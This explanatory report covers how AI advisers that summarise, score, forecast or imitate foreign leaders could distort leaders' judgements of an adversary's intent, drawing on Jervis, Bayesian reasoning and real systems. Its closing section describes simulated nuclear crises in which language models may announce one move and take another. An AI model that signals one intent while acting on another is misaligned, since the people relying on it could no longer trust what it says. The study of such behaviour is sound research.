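# How AI advisers could distort leaders' reading of an adversary's intentions in a crisis

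## How leaders judge what an adversary intends

In an international crisis, governments face a sudden risk of war and have little time to decide how to respond. Each must judge the other side's intentions from troop movements, satellite photographs, intercepted messages and speeches, which nearly always fit more than one explanation. Leaders have often judged wrongly. Political scientists use the term "misperception" for the gap between what a leader believes about an adversary and what is true. Much of what they know about it goes back to Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), which set out fourteen hypotheses about how statesmen misread one another.

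AI systems now do part of this work by summarising reports, forecasting an adversary's next move and playing the adversary in simulations. An AI adviser is a system of this kind whose assessments, forecasts or options reach the people who decide, but which makes no decisions itself. It might correct errors that leaders commonly make, such as mirror-imaging (assuming that an adversary reasons as they do), overconfidence, and the groupthink of close-knit advisers. It might also repeat those errors faster and with more apparent authority. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how the errors arise without AI.

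### Intent and capability

Intent is what an adversary means to do and why. A CIA paper on intelligence estimates, borrowing the idea from the armed forces, defines capability as any course of action or development within the adversary's capacity. Forty divisions on a border give a country the capability to invade, but they do not show whether it means to invade, to frighten its neighbour into a concession, or to guard against an attack it fears.

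Intent is harder to observe than capability, although capability is not easy to judge either. Jervis (1988) pointed out in *War and Misperception* that only a war reveals the true military balance, and the historian Ernest May has even argued that the governments of 1914 read one another's intentions better than one another's strength. But an analyst can photograph and count tanks, and no country can build an air force quickly. Intent can't be photographed or counted, and an adversary planning a surprise will hide it. Jervis notes that the German and Japanese governments sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors in order to deceive their enemies more effectively. Intent can also change within hours, sometimes because of what the observer has just done, and it may not yet be settled. For Jervis, a state's intention is how it expects to behave in many circumstances that may or may not arise.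 States seldom have a worked-out plan for all of these, and a government may not know how it would act in a situation it has never faced.

Even with the archives open, historians still disagree about whether Germany sought to dominate Europe before 1914. Political scientists disagree about whether one great power can ever read another's intentions with confidence. Sebastian Rosato called them inscrutable, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) published replies in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

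A forecast can also fail because the forecaster misjudged the adversary's situation, even if he understood its motives. When another state does something unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives. Jervis raised the possibility that misreading its situation is the more common mistake, but he did not test it.

### Signals

Governments cannot see each other's intentions directly, so they send signals, which are acts or statements meant to tell the other side something about their intentions or resolve. Resolve is the willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way.

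An aggressor can announce peaceful aims as easily as a peaceful state can. The standard answer is to look for costly signals, which use up resources the state cannot recover or limit what it can do later. Examples include pulling an army out of a foreign war and joining a binding arms treaty. A state with hostile plans would be less willing to take such steps. Statements that neither use up resources nor limit the state's options are called cheap talk, and on a strict reading of the theory an observer should ignore them. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, used a mathematical model of crisis bargaining to show that this is too strict. A state that hears a threat can do more than back down or stand firm. It can arm, look for new allies or strike first. Making a threat is therefore dangerous, so even cheap talk can carry information.

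The other side may still misread a signal. Shortly before the Spanish-American War of 1898, President William McKinley gave a speech meant as a strong warning that Spain must make major concessions over Cuba or face American intervention. Jervis recounts that the Spanish government, which was more afraid of American aid to the Cuban rebels, searched the speech for references to such aid. It dwelt on passages that McKinley thought minor and hurried past the ones he thought vital.

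Officials can misread messages from their own government too. On 27 November 1941 Washington told General Short, the army commander at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage, which was his main worry. Jervis argues that sender and receiver each assume the other has the same background information, and that people who have spent weeks on a message find its meaning obvious because they know what to look for.

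A threat can backfire even when its target understands it. President Theodore Roosevelt once declared that he would send troops to Cuba if the fighting there led to raids on American property. According to Jervis in *Deterrence and Perception*, both Cuban factions expected an intervention to help them, so both began harassing Americans and their property.

Like people, software interprets military movements in light of what it has learned before. In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that a system which learns from past deployments would tend to treat war as improbable, since such deployments are common and wars are rare. For the same study, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a fictional crisis between two nuclear powers in 2023. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and intelligence work,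 and the other did not. Players wanted to send more surveillance craft to the region, but worried that the rival's AI-aided warning system could not tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Even so, the two groups chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic and military responses, with no statistically significant difference. With so few players, however, the games could have detected only a large difference.

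### How beliefs shape what leaders see

People interpret new information to fit what they already believe, and the more ambiguous the information, the more their beliefs shape the interpretation. Jervis based this partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the altered cards and at first often mistook them for ordinary ones. Once they had correctly identified one, they recognised the next much more quickly. A leader who has no category for what an adversary is doing, or has one but does not believe it applies, tends to mistake the action for something more familiar.

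Jervis mostly declines to call this irrational. Nobody could revise a view of another country with every stray report, least of all when that country may be planting false ones. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but both fitted ambiguous German acts to their own hypotheses in much the same way. Jervis does think, however, that decision-makers cling to an established view too long more often than they drop it too soon. Nearly four decades later, the commission that examined American intelligence before the 2003 Iraq war reached a similar conclusion. In a passage that RAND quotes, it found that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

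Leaders also tend to see an adversary as more centralised and deliberate than it is. They know from experience how much of their own government's conduct comes from bargaining, muddle and ignored instructions, but they see only the other government's actions and look for the plan behind them. In the late 1880s American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle their dispute over the islands. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's conduct was official policy, and grew more suspicious.

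Leaders also underrate the threat they pose to others. A government that means no harm assumes that others can see this, so when others arm or protest, it blames their malice. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu River on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would step in to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese knew America was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders, Jervis writes, still thought they had given no cause for alarm and put the intervention down to China's fixed hostility. Similarly, few Britons in 1907 could see how their empire looked to foreigners, though Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the British Foreign Office, tried to warn them. To a foreigner reading the British press, he wrote, the empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", with gouty fingers and toes that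 nobody could approach without setting off a scream.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Leaders can overrate an adversary's hostility or underrate it, and political scientists have built a model of how wars start around each mistake.

In the spiral model, the two sides have differences they could settle, but each mistakes the other's defensive steps for hostile ones. One side threatens or punishes the other and expects better behaviour. The other, frightened or angry, arms itself and hardens its aims. The first side decides that it was too mild and punishes harder. The usual example is the First World War. In the deterrence model, one side gives way, hoping to satisfy the other. The other side concludes that threats work, demands more, and does not believe the warnings when they finally become serious. The usual example is the Second World War, which began after Britain and France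 yielded to Hitler at Munich. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for a course on American foreign policy, describes conciliation as safer in a spiral and firmness as safer against an aggressor.

Suppose a rival moves an armoured brigade up to a disputed border. If the rival is afraid, sending a brigade in reply confirms its fear, and it is better to reassure it, perhaps by holding back and offering talks. But if the rival is testing how much it can take, holding back encourages it to go further, and it is better to reinforce and warn. The brigade looks the same from the air in both cases. This is why Jervis saw the argument between supporters of the two models, which in his day was largely about the Soviet Union, as a dispute more about what a particular state wanted than about theory.

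To tell the cases apart, the MIT OpenCourseWare handout proposes asking whether the other state is an aggressor, whether it sees itself as one, and whether it believes its demands are legitimate. A state that knows it wants more than it admits will take a concession as a sign of weakness, whereas one that sincerely believes in its claim may be dangerous to refuse. Another question is whether the concession, such as a strip of high ground, would make the other side strong enough to want more. Only this last question is mainly about capability, while the others depend on what the adversary thinks.

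Rising hostility does not prove that a spiral is under way. The United States and Japan answered each other with increasingly harsh measures through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis thinks the exchange mostly revealed an existing conflict: Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States would fight rather than allow it. The models do not fit their own textbook wars very well either. Jervis thinks the Second World War would have come even if Hitler had judged his opponents correctly. Since leaders often cannot tell which situation they are in, he recommends policies that combine firmness with reassurance and will not fail disastrously if the guess about intent is wrong. He admits that neither governments nor scholars have really worked out how to do this.

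### Bayes' rule

How far should a piece of evidence move a leader's belief? Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century thinker Thomas Bayes, gives the answer that probability theory requires. Start from how likely the hypothesis was before the evidence came in. Then adjust for how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In odds, this is one multiplication:

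posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Say a leader puts the chance that a rival is preparing an attack at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. The rival then calls up its reservists. Suppose a state preparing to attack would do this 60 per cent of the time, and a state that is merely nervous 30 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 30, or 2, so the odds double to 2 to 4 and the probability of attack rises from 20 to 33 per cent. A common mistake is to focus on the 60 per cent and forget that an attack was improbable before the call-up. Psychologists call this neglect of the base rate, and *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, an article on the leaders of nuclear states, counts it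 among the effects of overconfidence.

A second leader might start with odds of 4 to 1 that an attack is coming. The same call-up raises those odds to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. Both leaders have reasoned correctly and are still far apart, which helps show why Jervis would not call it irrational to read new evidence in the light of old beliefs.

The rule does forbid counting evidence as support for one hypothesis when it fits both equally well. In April 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would have started out on the same course. The likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the odds should have stayed about the same, and the invasion came as a surprise. Jervis says only that the British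 and Norwegians should have been a bit less confident in their reading, not that it was foolish. Hitler's earlier demands had been hard to interpret for the same reason. As long as he claimed only areas where Germans lived, his conduct fitted both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite all Germans. His seizure of the Czech lands in March 1939 fitted only unlimited ambition.

No one has reliable figures on how often nervous states call up reservists, because serious crises are too rare and too different from one another for anyone to compile them.

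### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Bayes' rule also doesn't specify which evidence to look at. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* to find out which evidence people used. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, American views of the Soviet Union during President Carter's term, and American views of it during President Reagan's second term. Existing theories held that observers should watch an adversary's military strength or its costly actions. Her selective attention theory predicted that leaders and intelligence services would watch different things, and it fit the records better than either rival theory did.

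Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the adversary in person. After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Hitler had risked nothing by giving private assurances, and some in the Cabinet thought his record of broken promises was better evidence. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of the Soviet Union, with a better result. Actions that involved real risk or sacrifice changed only some leaders' views. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still saw the Soviet Union as expansionist after all of Gorbachev's concessions, and Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw even the invasion of Afghanistan as mere opportunism.

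Intelligence services inferred an adversary's intentions from its weapons. When the British Chiefs of Staff discussed German intentions at all, they reasoned from the pace of rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to expertise. An organisation that has spent years tracking an arsenal will rely on what it knows best, even when information about weapons cannot settle the question. American estimates were sometimes circular, because analysts projected Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions and then inferred Soviet intentions from the projection.

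Her cases all involve Western democracies judging the long-term aims of dictatorships, not their intentions in a crisis of a few days. She did not ask whose judgement was correct. The evidence on intelligence services is also weaker for Britain than for the United States, because the Foreign Office handled British political intelligence. Even so, the choice of indicators is still a practical matter, and a recent article in War on the Rocks urges American intelligence to give leaders' statements more weight as signs of intent. An AI adviser that worked from an agency's files would start with that agency's choice of evidence.

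### The Cuban missile crisis

Scholars have tested ideas about intent on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 more than on any other crisis. After an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy debated in secret for days with a group of advisers known as ExComm, and chose a naval blockade over an air strike. On 26 and 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent two letters, the second with harsher terms than the first. Also on the 27th, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's authorization. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

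The missiles in Cuba surprised Washington partly because, as Jervis notes, it believed the Soviet government had understood its message that such a step was unacceptable. Once photographs had established what was on the island, Kennedy still had to judge how far the Soviet Union would go. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* uses this to argue that more data on weapons would not have told him what he needed to know. He put the chance of war at no more than even, and seems to have meant armed conflict of some kind, not necessarily nuclear war.

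### What a language model is

Many AI advisers are now built on language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Developers train such a model in stages. First, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After its predictions, an algorithm adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the correct token more probable. To predict text well, the model has to learn much of what the text contains, including grammar, facts and how people have written about enemies, threats and wars. Developers then train the model to answer questions helpfully. They give it examples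 of good answers, reward replies that human or automated raters prefer, and set it problems whose results a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and can search documents or run programs as they work.

A judgement about what a government meant to do cannot be checked as a computer checks a proof, or as a forecast that one state will attack another by June can be checked once the date has passed. Even the archives may not settle what the government intended. When a model gives an attack a 70 per cent chance, it generates that figure token by token, like the rest of its answer. The figure may not match what Bayes' rule would give on the same evidence, and only a long record of such forecasts can show how often they come true.

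## What an AI adviser does when it models an adversary

AI advisers model an adversary's intentions in four main ways. They summarise reports about the adversary, add up warning signs, forecast its next move, or answer questions as if they were its leader. Many products do several of these.

Suppose again that a rival has moved an armoured brigade up to a disputed border. Software could use the same reports to give a leader any of four outputs: "The rival is massing armour on the border", "Warning level: high", "70 per cent chance of attack within a month" or "I will not back down". Assumptions about what the rival wants can shape each output, but at different points in the process.

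### Summarising reports

The CIA has built a tool called Osiris. It writes annotated summaries of unclassified material that anyone can find or buy, and it answers follow-up questions. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies used it.

A tool of this kind usually starts by searching stored documents for those that match the analyst's request. It passes them to a language model with an instruction, and the model writes the summary. An analyst checks the summary, and a shortened version may reach a leader's briefing.

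A model's summary can suggest what the rival wants even if nobody has asked it that question. The sources affect the summary, because open sources include the rival's speeches and newspapers but not its secret orders. The instruction matters too, since "summarise the threat from the brigade" can produce a different summary from "summarise what the brigade has done". The wording can also mislead. Suppose the reports state that the rival's president threatened his neighbour on Monday, that the brigade arrived at the border on Tuesday, and that it exercises in the area every autumn. "After Monday's threat, the rival massed armour on the border" contains no false statement, but it makes the threat look like the reason for the move and leaves out the annual exercises.

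Some tools also select which reports a commander sees. According to the website CW Pakistan, researchers at a Chinese military university in March 2026 described a system that filters out battlefield "background noise" and shows commanders where the real dangers are. To do that, the software needs criteria for what counts as a danger. A report that the brigade brought no ammunition might be the best evidence that it is only exercising, but a filter designed to find dangers could discard it.

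An adversary can also plant reports, and an accurate summary of those reports would help the adversary. Bajak quotes Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, who compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing pieces and adding pieces from another.

Language models save analysts time. The French defence company Thales (2026) advertises an image-analysis product, MINDS, that uses them to cut the time it takes to write a report from 30 minutes to 10. Analysts would catch more of these problems if they spent the other 20 minutes reading the original material, but not if they used the time to write three times as many reports.

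### Scoring warning indicators

Intelligence services have long kept lists of signs they would expect before an attack. Software can look for these signs in incoming reports and combine them into a score. The KGB had a computer model for this purpose in the 1980s.

*AI in support of complex decision-making* (Desclaux, 2019), a set of slides by a retired French general, gives an unusually full example. The slides present ANTICIPE, an assistant for military headquarters that Thales now sells, and one is headed "Reading the Mind of the Enemy". In the example, NATO has sent forces to Tytan, an invented country with a hostile neighbour, Kamon. The commander's staff list ten things he most needs to know, including whether Kamon or its proxies are preparing a major offensive. Under that question they list triggers, such as border violations and the behaviour of the Elkaim militias, and under the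 triggers they list cues, which are small signs that could easily be mistaken for noise.

A radio message then warns that Elkaim fighters have shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missiles. The software matches the message to a cue, the cue to the trigger about militia behaviour, and the trigger to the question about an offensive. The commander restricts helicopter flights and prepares air patrols.

Restricting the flights makes sense whatever the militia is planning, because the missiles are dangerous. But the message was about capability. It became evidence of an offensive because somebody had put it on that list, and a militia might also acquire such missiles because it is afraid of helicopters. None of the ten questions is about whether Kamon expects NATO to attack. In another report in the example, Kamon's news media announce that the country will deploy S-400 anti-aircraft missiles "to counter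 NATO aggression". In the scheme, S-400 activity counts as a sign that Kamon is closing Tytan's airspace. Desclaux lists avoiding personal and organisational bias among the system's benefits, and the system does prompt commanders to ask whether their assumptions still hold, but the people who write the list still decide what the software can detect.

They also decide how much each cue counts. Desclaux's slides mention weights but give no formula. The simplest method is to add up the weights of all the cues that have appeared, and Bayes' rule shows what those weights should be. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into a sum:

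log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of cue 1 + log likelihood ratio of cue 2 + …

The weight of a cue should therefore be the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A cue that is as common before an exercise as before an attack has a ratio of 1, so its weight should be zero. Adding the weights is also valid only if the cues are independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, one cue does not change the probability of another.

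Suppose the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and four cues appear: troops near the border, an airspace violation, GPS jamming and a call-up of reservists. If the designers give each cue a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds rise sixteenfold to 4 to 1, and the leader reads that an attack is 80 per cent likely. But a big exercise might produce the first three cues just as often as an attack would. In that case only the call-up counts, and the right figure from the same reports is 33 per cent.

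Thales' *Artificial Intelligence for command and control centers* (2026) describes a more recent product that goes further, working in three steps. The software first detects tanks and tracks them. It then groups them into platoons and works out how they have deployed. The last step includes "inference of intentions", in which the software uses Bayesian reasoning and a knowledge base prepared in advance by people to infer what the platoons probably mean to do. Thales also uses the enemy's military doctrine to suggest what mission its units may have. Once the system has identified the enemy's intentions, it can propose orders in response.

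The intentions here are those of platoons. A platoon may mean to seize a bridge because its government wants a war or because it is on a training exercise, so identifying the platoon's intention correctly tells a leader little about the government's. Doctrine mostly describes how an army fights, so a system that relies on it is likely to interpret movements as parts of a battle. That is reasonable once fighting has started, but in a crisis the leader's main question is whether the adversary intends to fight, and the system would be assuming that it does.

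### Forecasting the next move

A system can forecast conflict without modelling what the adversary wants. Conflict Forecast, an academic project, sorts six million news articles from the past 40 years by subject and looks for patterns that came before earlier wars. In April 2023 it picked up an unusual amount of discussion of military activity in the Russian media. The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023) quotes one of the project's researchers as saying that this might have been a sign of the mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group two months later. The article count could not show whether Wagner's commanders were planning anything.

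Forecasts of this sort are easier to make for countries that have just been at war. The project estimates that about 90 per cent of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one. A system could therefore score well by repeatedly flagging the same troubled countries, yet be of little use in a confrontation between two powers that have been at peace for decades.

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, does say something about intent. Bajak reports that it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80 per cent certainty four months ahead, for an American government client. Its system, Guardian, draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data, including news and satellite images. Rhombus's chief executive, Anshu Roy, told The National that the software first detected unusual activity at strategically important places, then searched its records for the people who mattered there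 and examined what they were buying. Roy said the results, "once interpreted in context", showed people doing what one does "when you're preparing for the long haul".

Inferring intent requires interpreting the evidence. Soldiers who buy supplies for a long stay may be about to invade, or their government may want to keep up the pressure on its neighbour for months. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without invading. Rhombus's correct reading counts in its favour, but Bajak gives no source for the 80 per cent, and neither he nor The National reports how often the company expected attacks that never came.

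Stone (2021), in *U.S. builds new software tool to predict actions*, reported that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command had built software to predict whether an arms sale, a naval voyage or a congressional visit to Taiwan would provoke an outsized Chinese reaction. The software calculated "strategic friction" from events since early 2020 and let officials check plans up to four months ahead. Stone does not call it AI, and The Next Web's *The US says it has a tool* (2021) criticized the official who described it for giving little detail about how it worked.

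Any such score needs a theory of what provokes China. RAND's *Managing Escalation While Competing Effectively in the Indo-Pacific* sets out such a theory openly, without software. It identifies the factors that drive Chinese thinking, then assesses how an American activity affects each one, based on its location, the allies involved, the military capabilities displayed and the publicity around it. It also ranks possible Chinese reactions by intensity.

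Software that learns from past events depends on the same judgements, which analysts supply as labels. In October 2021, for example, China's armed forces issued a statement condemning the passage of an American and a Canadian warship between Taiwan and the mainland. Whether the tool warns against similar voyages depends on whether analysts label that statement a strong reaction or a routine one. They must also decide which American act, if any, China was responding to. When Stone wrote, the data covered less than two years and included no war over Taiwan.

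The tool could still help officials avoid Acheson's mistake of 1950 by making them consider how each planned step will look from Beijing, even if its scores are rough.

There may be a limit to how far forecasts of this kind can improve. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares them with weather forecasts, which are reliable for only about a week even though they rest on known physical laws and plentiful measurements. Human decisions are harder to observe and less well understood, and some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. After enough tosses of a fair coin, one can be sure that heads comes up half the time and still be unable to predict the next toss. An undecided adversary is in some ways like that coin. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend extra scrutiny for any system that predicts what people will do.

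*AI For Strategic Warning*, published in April 2025 by the American think tank SCSP, concluded that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably, though it added that the technology was changing quickly. Human forecasters can be unreliable too. Henry Wilkinson, the intelligence chief of a risk consultancy, told The National that many Middle East experts had failed to predict the Arab uprisings of 2010, and that a program would probably have judged the countries at risk a little more objectively. Chinese military researchers who used commercial language models to predict battlefield movements also hoped for more objectivity. In a passage quoted in iHLS's *China’s New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield*, they argue that people's persistent beliefs lead them to overestimate or underestimate threats. They admitted that their system was not foolproof.

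### Playing the adversary

The CIA also has a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. According to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, the agency developed it over about two years to help with its profiles of leaders, which analysts compile from secret and public information. The agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praised how quickly and cheaply it had gone into use. The article does not explain how the chatbot works or how often its answers matched what the real leaders later did.

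The simplest way to simulate an adversary's leader is to give a language model a written profile of him and tell it to answer as him. An analyst might then ask how he would respond if a brigade arrived at his border. The model produces an answer, such as "I will not back down", from the profile, the question and what it learned in training.

If the profile given to a model describes a leader as an ideologue, the model will tend to answer as an ideologue would. Its answers also depend on its training text, and much of what it has learned about a leader comes from the leader's own speeches and from what journalists and opponents have written. Speeches are partly signals, and leaders often use them to look more resolute, or more peaceful, than they are. A model that had learned about Hitler from his assurances to Chamberlain would probably have given similar assurances when playing him.

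The answers also vary by chance, because the software picks each word from several likely ones. If an analyst asks the same question 20 times, the imitation might refuse to back down 14 times and propose talks 6 times. Reporting this as a 70 per cent chance that the leader will stand firm would be a mistake, because the figure describes how the model behaves with that profile and that question. Changing one adjective in the profile might shift it.

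Of the four kinds of output, this one is the hardest to recognise as an estimate. A reader can see that "70 per cent" is a forecast, but "I will not back down" sounds like something the leader said. It is safer to use this output to collect possibilities, such as an objection or a grievance that the analysts had overlooked, and then look for evidence of them elsewhere. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that she expected war games to be a "killer app" for AI. China's armed forces have a war-gaming system called War Skull, whose second version can adapt to different adversaries. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) notes that the system's value in real combat remains uncertain.

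### Systems that find targets

Companies use the word "intentions" loosely. Thales advertises NavSafe, a map of GPS jamming, as a way to "understand adversary intentions", although such a map mainly shows where the jamming is. Several of the best-known military AI systems are more like NavSafe than like the CIA's chatbot.

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sensors and helps commanders choose targets. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) says that Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's model Claude, and that the Pentagon is now using decision-support systems more widely in operations, most recently in Iran. The paper does not describe what Maven did there. In a hypothetical example, such a system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level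 and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The human who approves a strike chooses from options the software has already ranked.

A list of this kind is based on the assumption that the enemy is hostile. That is reasonable in a war, but in a crisis the leader still has to find out whether the other side means to fight. A government that used a wartime targeting system to analyze its rival's brigade would get a precise description of the tanks, and perhaps a plan for destroying them, but no assessment of whether the rival meant to use them.

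The Chinese company StarSee offers something similar. *Harnessed Lightning*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that StarSee is a private company whose software identifies foreign weapons in images, video and audio, then calculates a threat level from features such as firepower and manoeuvrability. Some accounts instead describe the product as a military system for understanding a crisis. The features it scores are all capabilities, so an American destroyer would presumably get the same score whether it had come to attack, to deter or to visit a port. A newer Chinese system, run by a language model, breaks up a request to analyse a port into finding the ships, classifying them and predicting traffic, according to The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026). The traffic prediction is a forecast, but it does not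 cover what a government wants.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has worked on problems with and without an adversary. Its In the Moment programme, which Probasco and colleagues mention, helps people decide whom to treat first in a medical emergency. Its COMPASS programme, announced in 2018, aimed to infer an adversary's intentions by taking actions and studying the response. Probing can yield better evidence than watching, but a nervous adversary may see the probe as a hostile act.

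### What is known about their use

The evidence that anyone uses these systems varies a great deal.

| System | What the user reads | Does it infer intent? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osiris | Summaries of open sources | Not by design | Thousands of analysts, according to Bajak |
| CIA leader chatbot | Answers in a foreign leader's voice | Yes | The CIA's technology chief discussed it publicly |
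| Indo-Pacific Command tool | Likely Chinese reactions to American plans | Indirectly, through reactions | A defence official described it to Stone |
| Guardian, from Rhombus | Unusual activity and forecasts of attack | Yes, with human interpretation | The company does not name its government customers |
| ANTICIPE | Warnings and suggested courses of action | Yes | Thales reports a test at a NATO exercise |
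| StarSee | Weapons and threat levels | No | The company claims military clients, but CSET could not confirm a purchase |
| Maven Smart System | Possible targets | No | American forces use it in operations |

In the ANTICIPE test in October 2023, ten people using the software acted as a shadow headquarters, and the organisers compared them with a real command of 1,000 people. Thales describes the set-up but not the result. The figures it publishes, such as cutting a decision cycle from 24 hours to minutes, are targets.

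The adversary's government may also have such advisers. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the Chinese military has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the military wants AI to process large amounts of public information for strategic decisions, and argues that the United States must therefore rethink how it sends signals. A warning meant for Chinese leaders might first pass through software that summarises or scores it.

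None of these accounts traces a decision on war or peace to an AI system's advice. Rhombus's forecast comes closest, since it concerned a real war and went to a government client months in advance, but neither Bajak nor The National says what the client did with it. Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises Rhombus, thinks clear indicators make it harder for leaders to pretend a danger isn't there. Weissgold doubted that any president would accept a judgement based only on "the black box just told me so".

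Some leaders consult chatbots themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. His spokesman said he did not enter sensitive information. That October, Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters he was using a chatbot to work on how he made decisions. Neither man said he had asked a chatbot what an adversary intended. A leader who asked this would get the summary, forecast or imitation directly, with no analyst to check where it came from.

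## How well language models predict an opponent in simulated crises

During a real crisis, nobody can check whether an AI adviser has read the adversary correctly, and sometimes nobody can afterwards. Researchers running a simulated crisis can compare a model's prediction with the opponent's next move within minutes. If another language model plays the opponent, they can also read the reasons it wrote down before it moved. Several groups have therefore set language models against one another in invented crises. Most counted how often the models escalated, but one study also recorded what each model expected its opponent to do on every turn.

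### Predicting a move and understanding the reason for it

Suppose a rival holds back for eleven turns of a twelve-turn crisis and attacks on the last. A forecaster that always predicts restraint will be right 92 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the rival's aims, but wrong on the turn that matters most. A forecaster that understood why the rival was holding back, perhaps because the rival expected to win by waiting, would at least know what might change the rival's mind. The two forecasters' track records may look identical as long as the rival's situation stays the same.

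Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Beyond Successful Play*. They had language models play repeated rounds of hide-and-seek in which each side chose one of two options. The seeker won if the choices matched, and the hider won if they differed. The opponents were programs, and some kept a running estimate of what the model would do next, so the researchers knew exactly what those programs predicted at every turn.

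When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told what its opponent believed, it picked the best reply 96 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent. When it had to work out the belief from the record of play, its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 for a rule that gave the same answer every time. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, played much better against one kind of opponent after training on records of earlier games, but in a small test its reports of what the opponent believed were still less accurate than the fixed answer.

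These opponents' only aim was to win the round. A government's aims are harder to work out because they may be mixed, hidden or undecided.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most detailed evidence on crises comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country, Alpha, had the better nuclear arsenal and a cautious young president. The other, Beta, had the larger army and an unpredictable premier. The games used seven scenarios with different stakes, such as a test of alliance loyalty or a race for rare minerals.

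Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own abilities. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence. In the decision phase, it announced what it would do (its signal) and then chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to predict the other's move rather than react to it. Afterwards, each side saw what the other had announced and done, and kept a list of the last five turns.

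The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Recalling an ambassador scored 10, a full-scale conventional assault 80, and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450. The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright.

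Payne then compared the forecasts with what the opponents did:

| Model | Average error | Overall tendency | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 51% | 8% |

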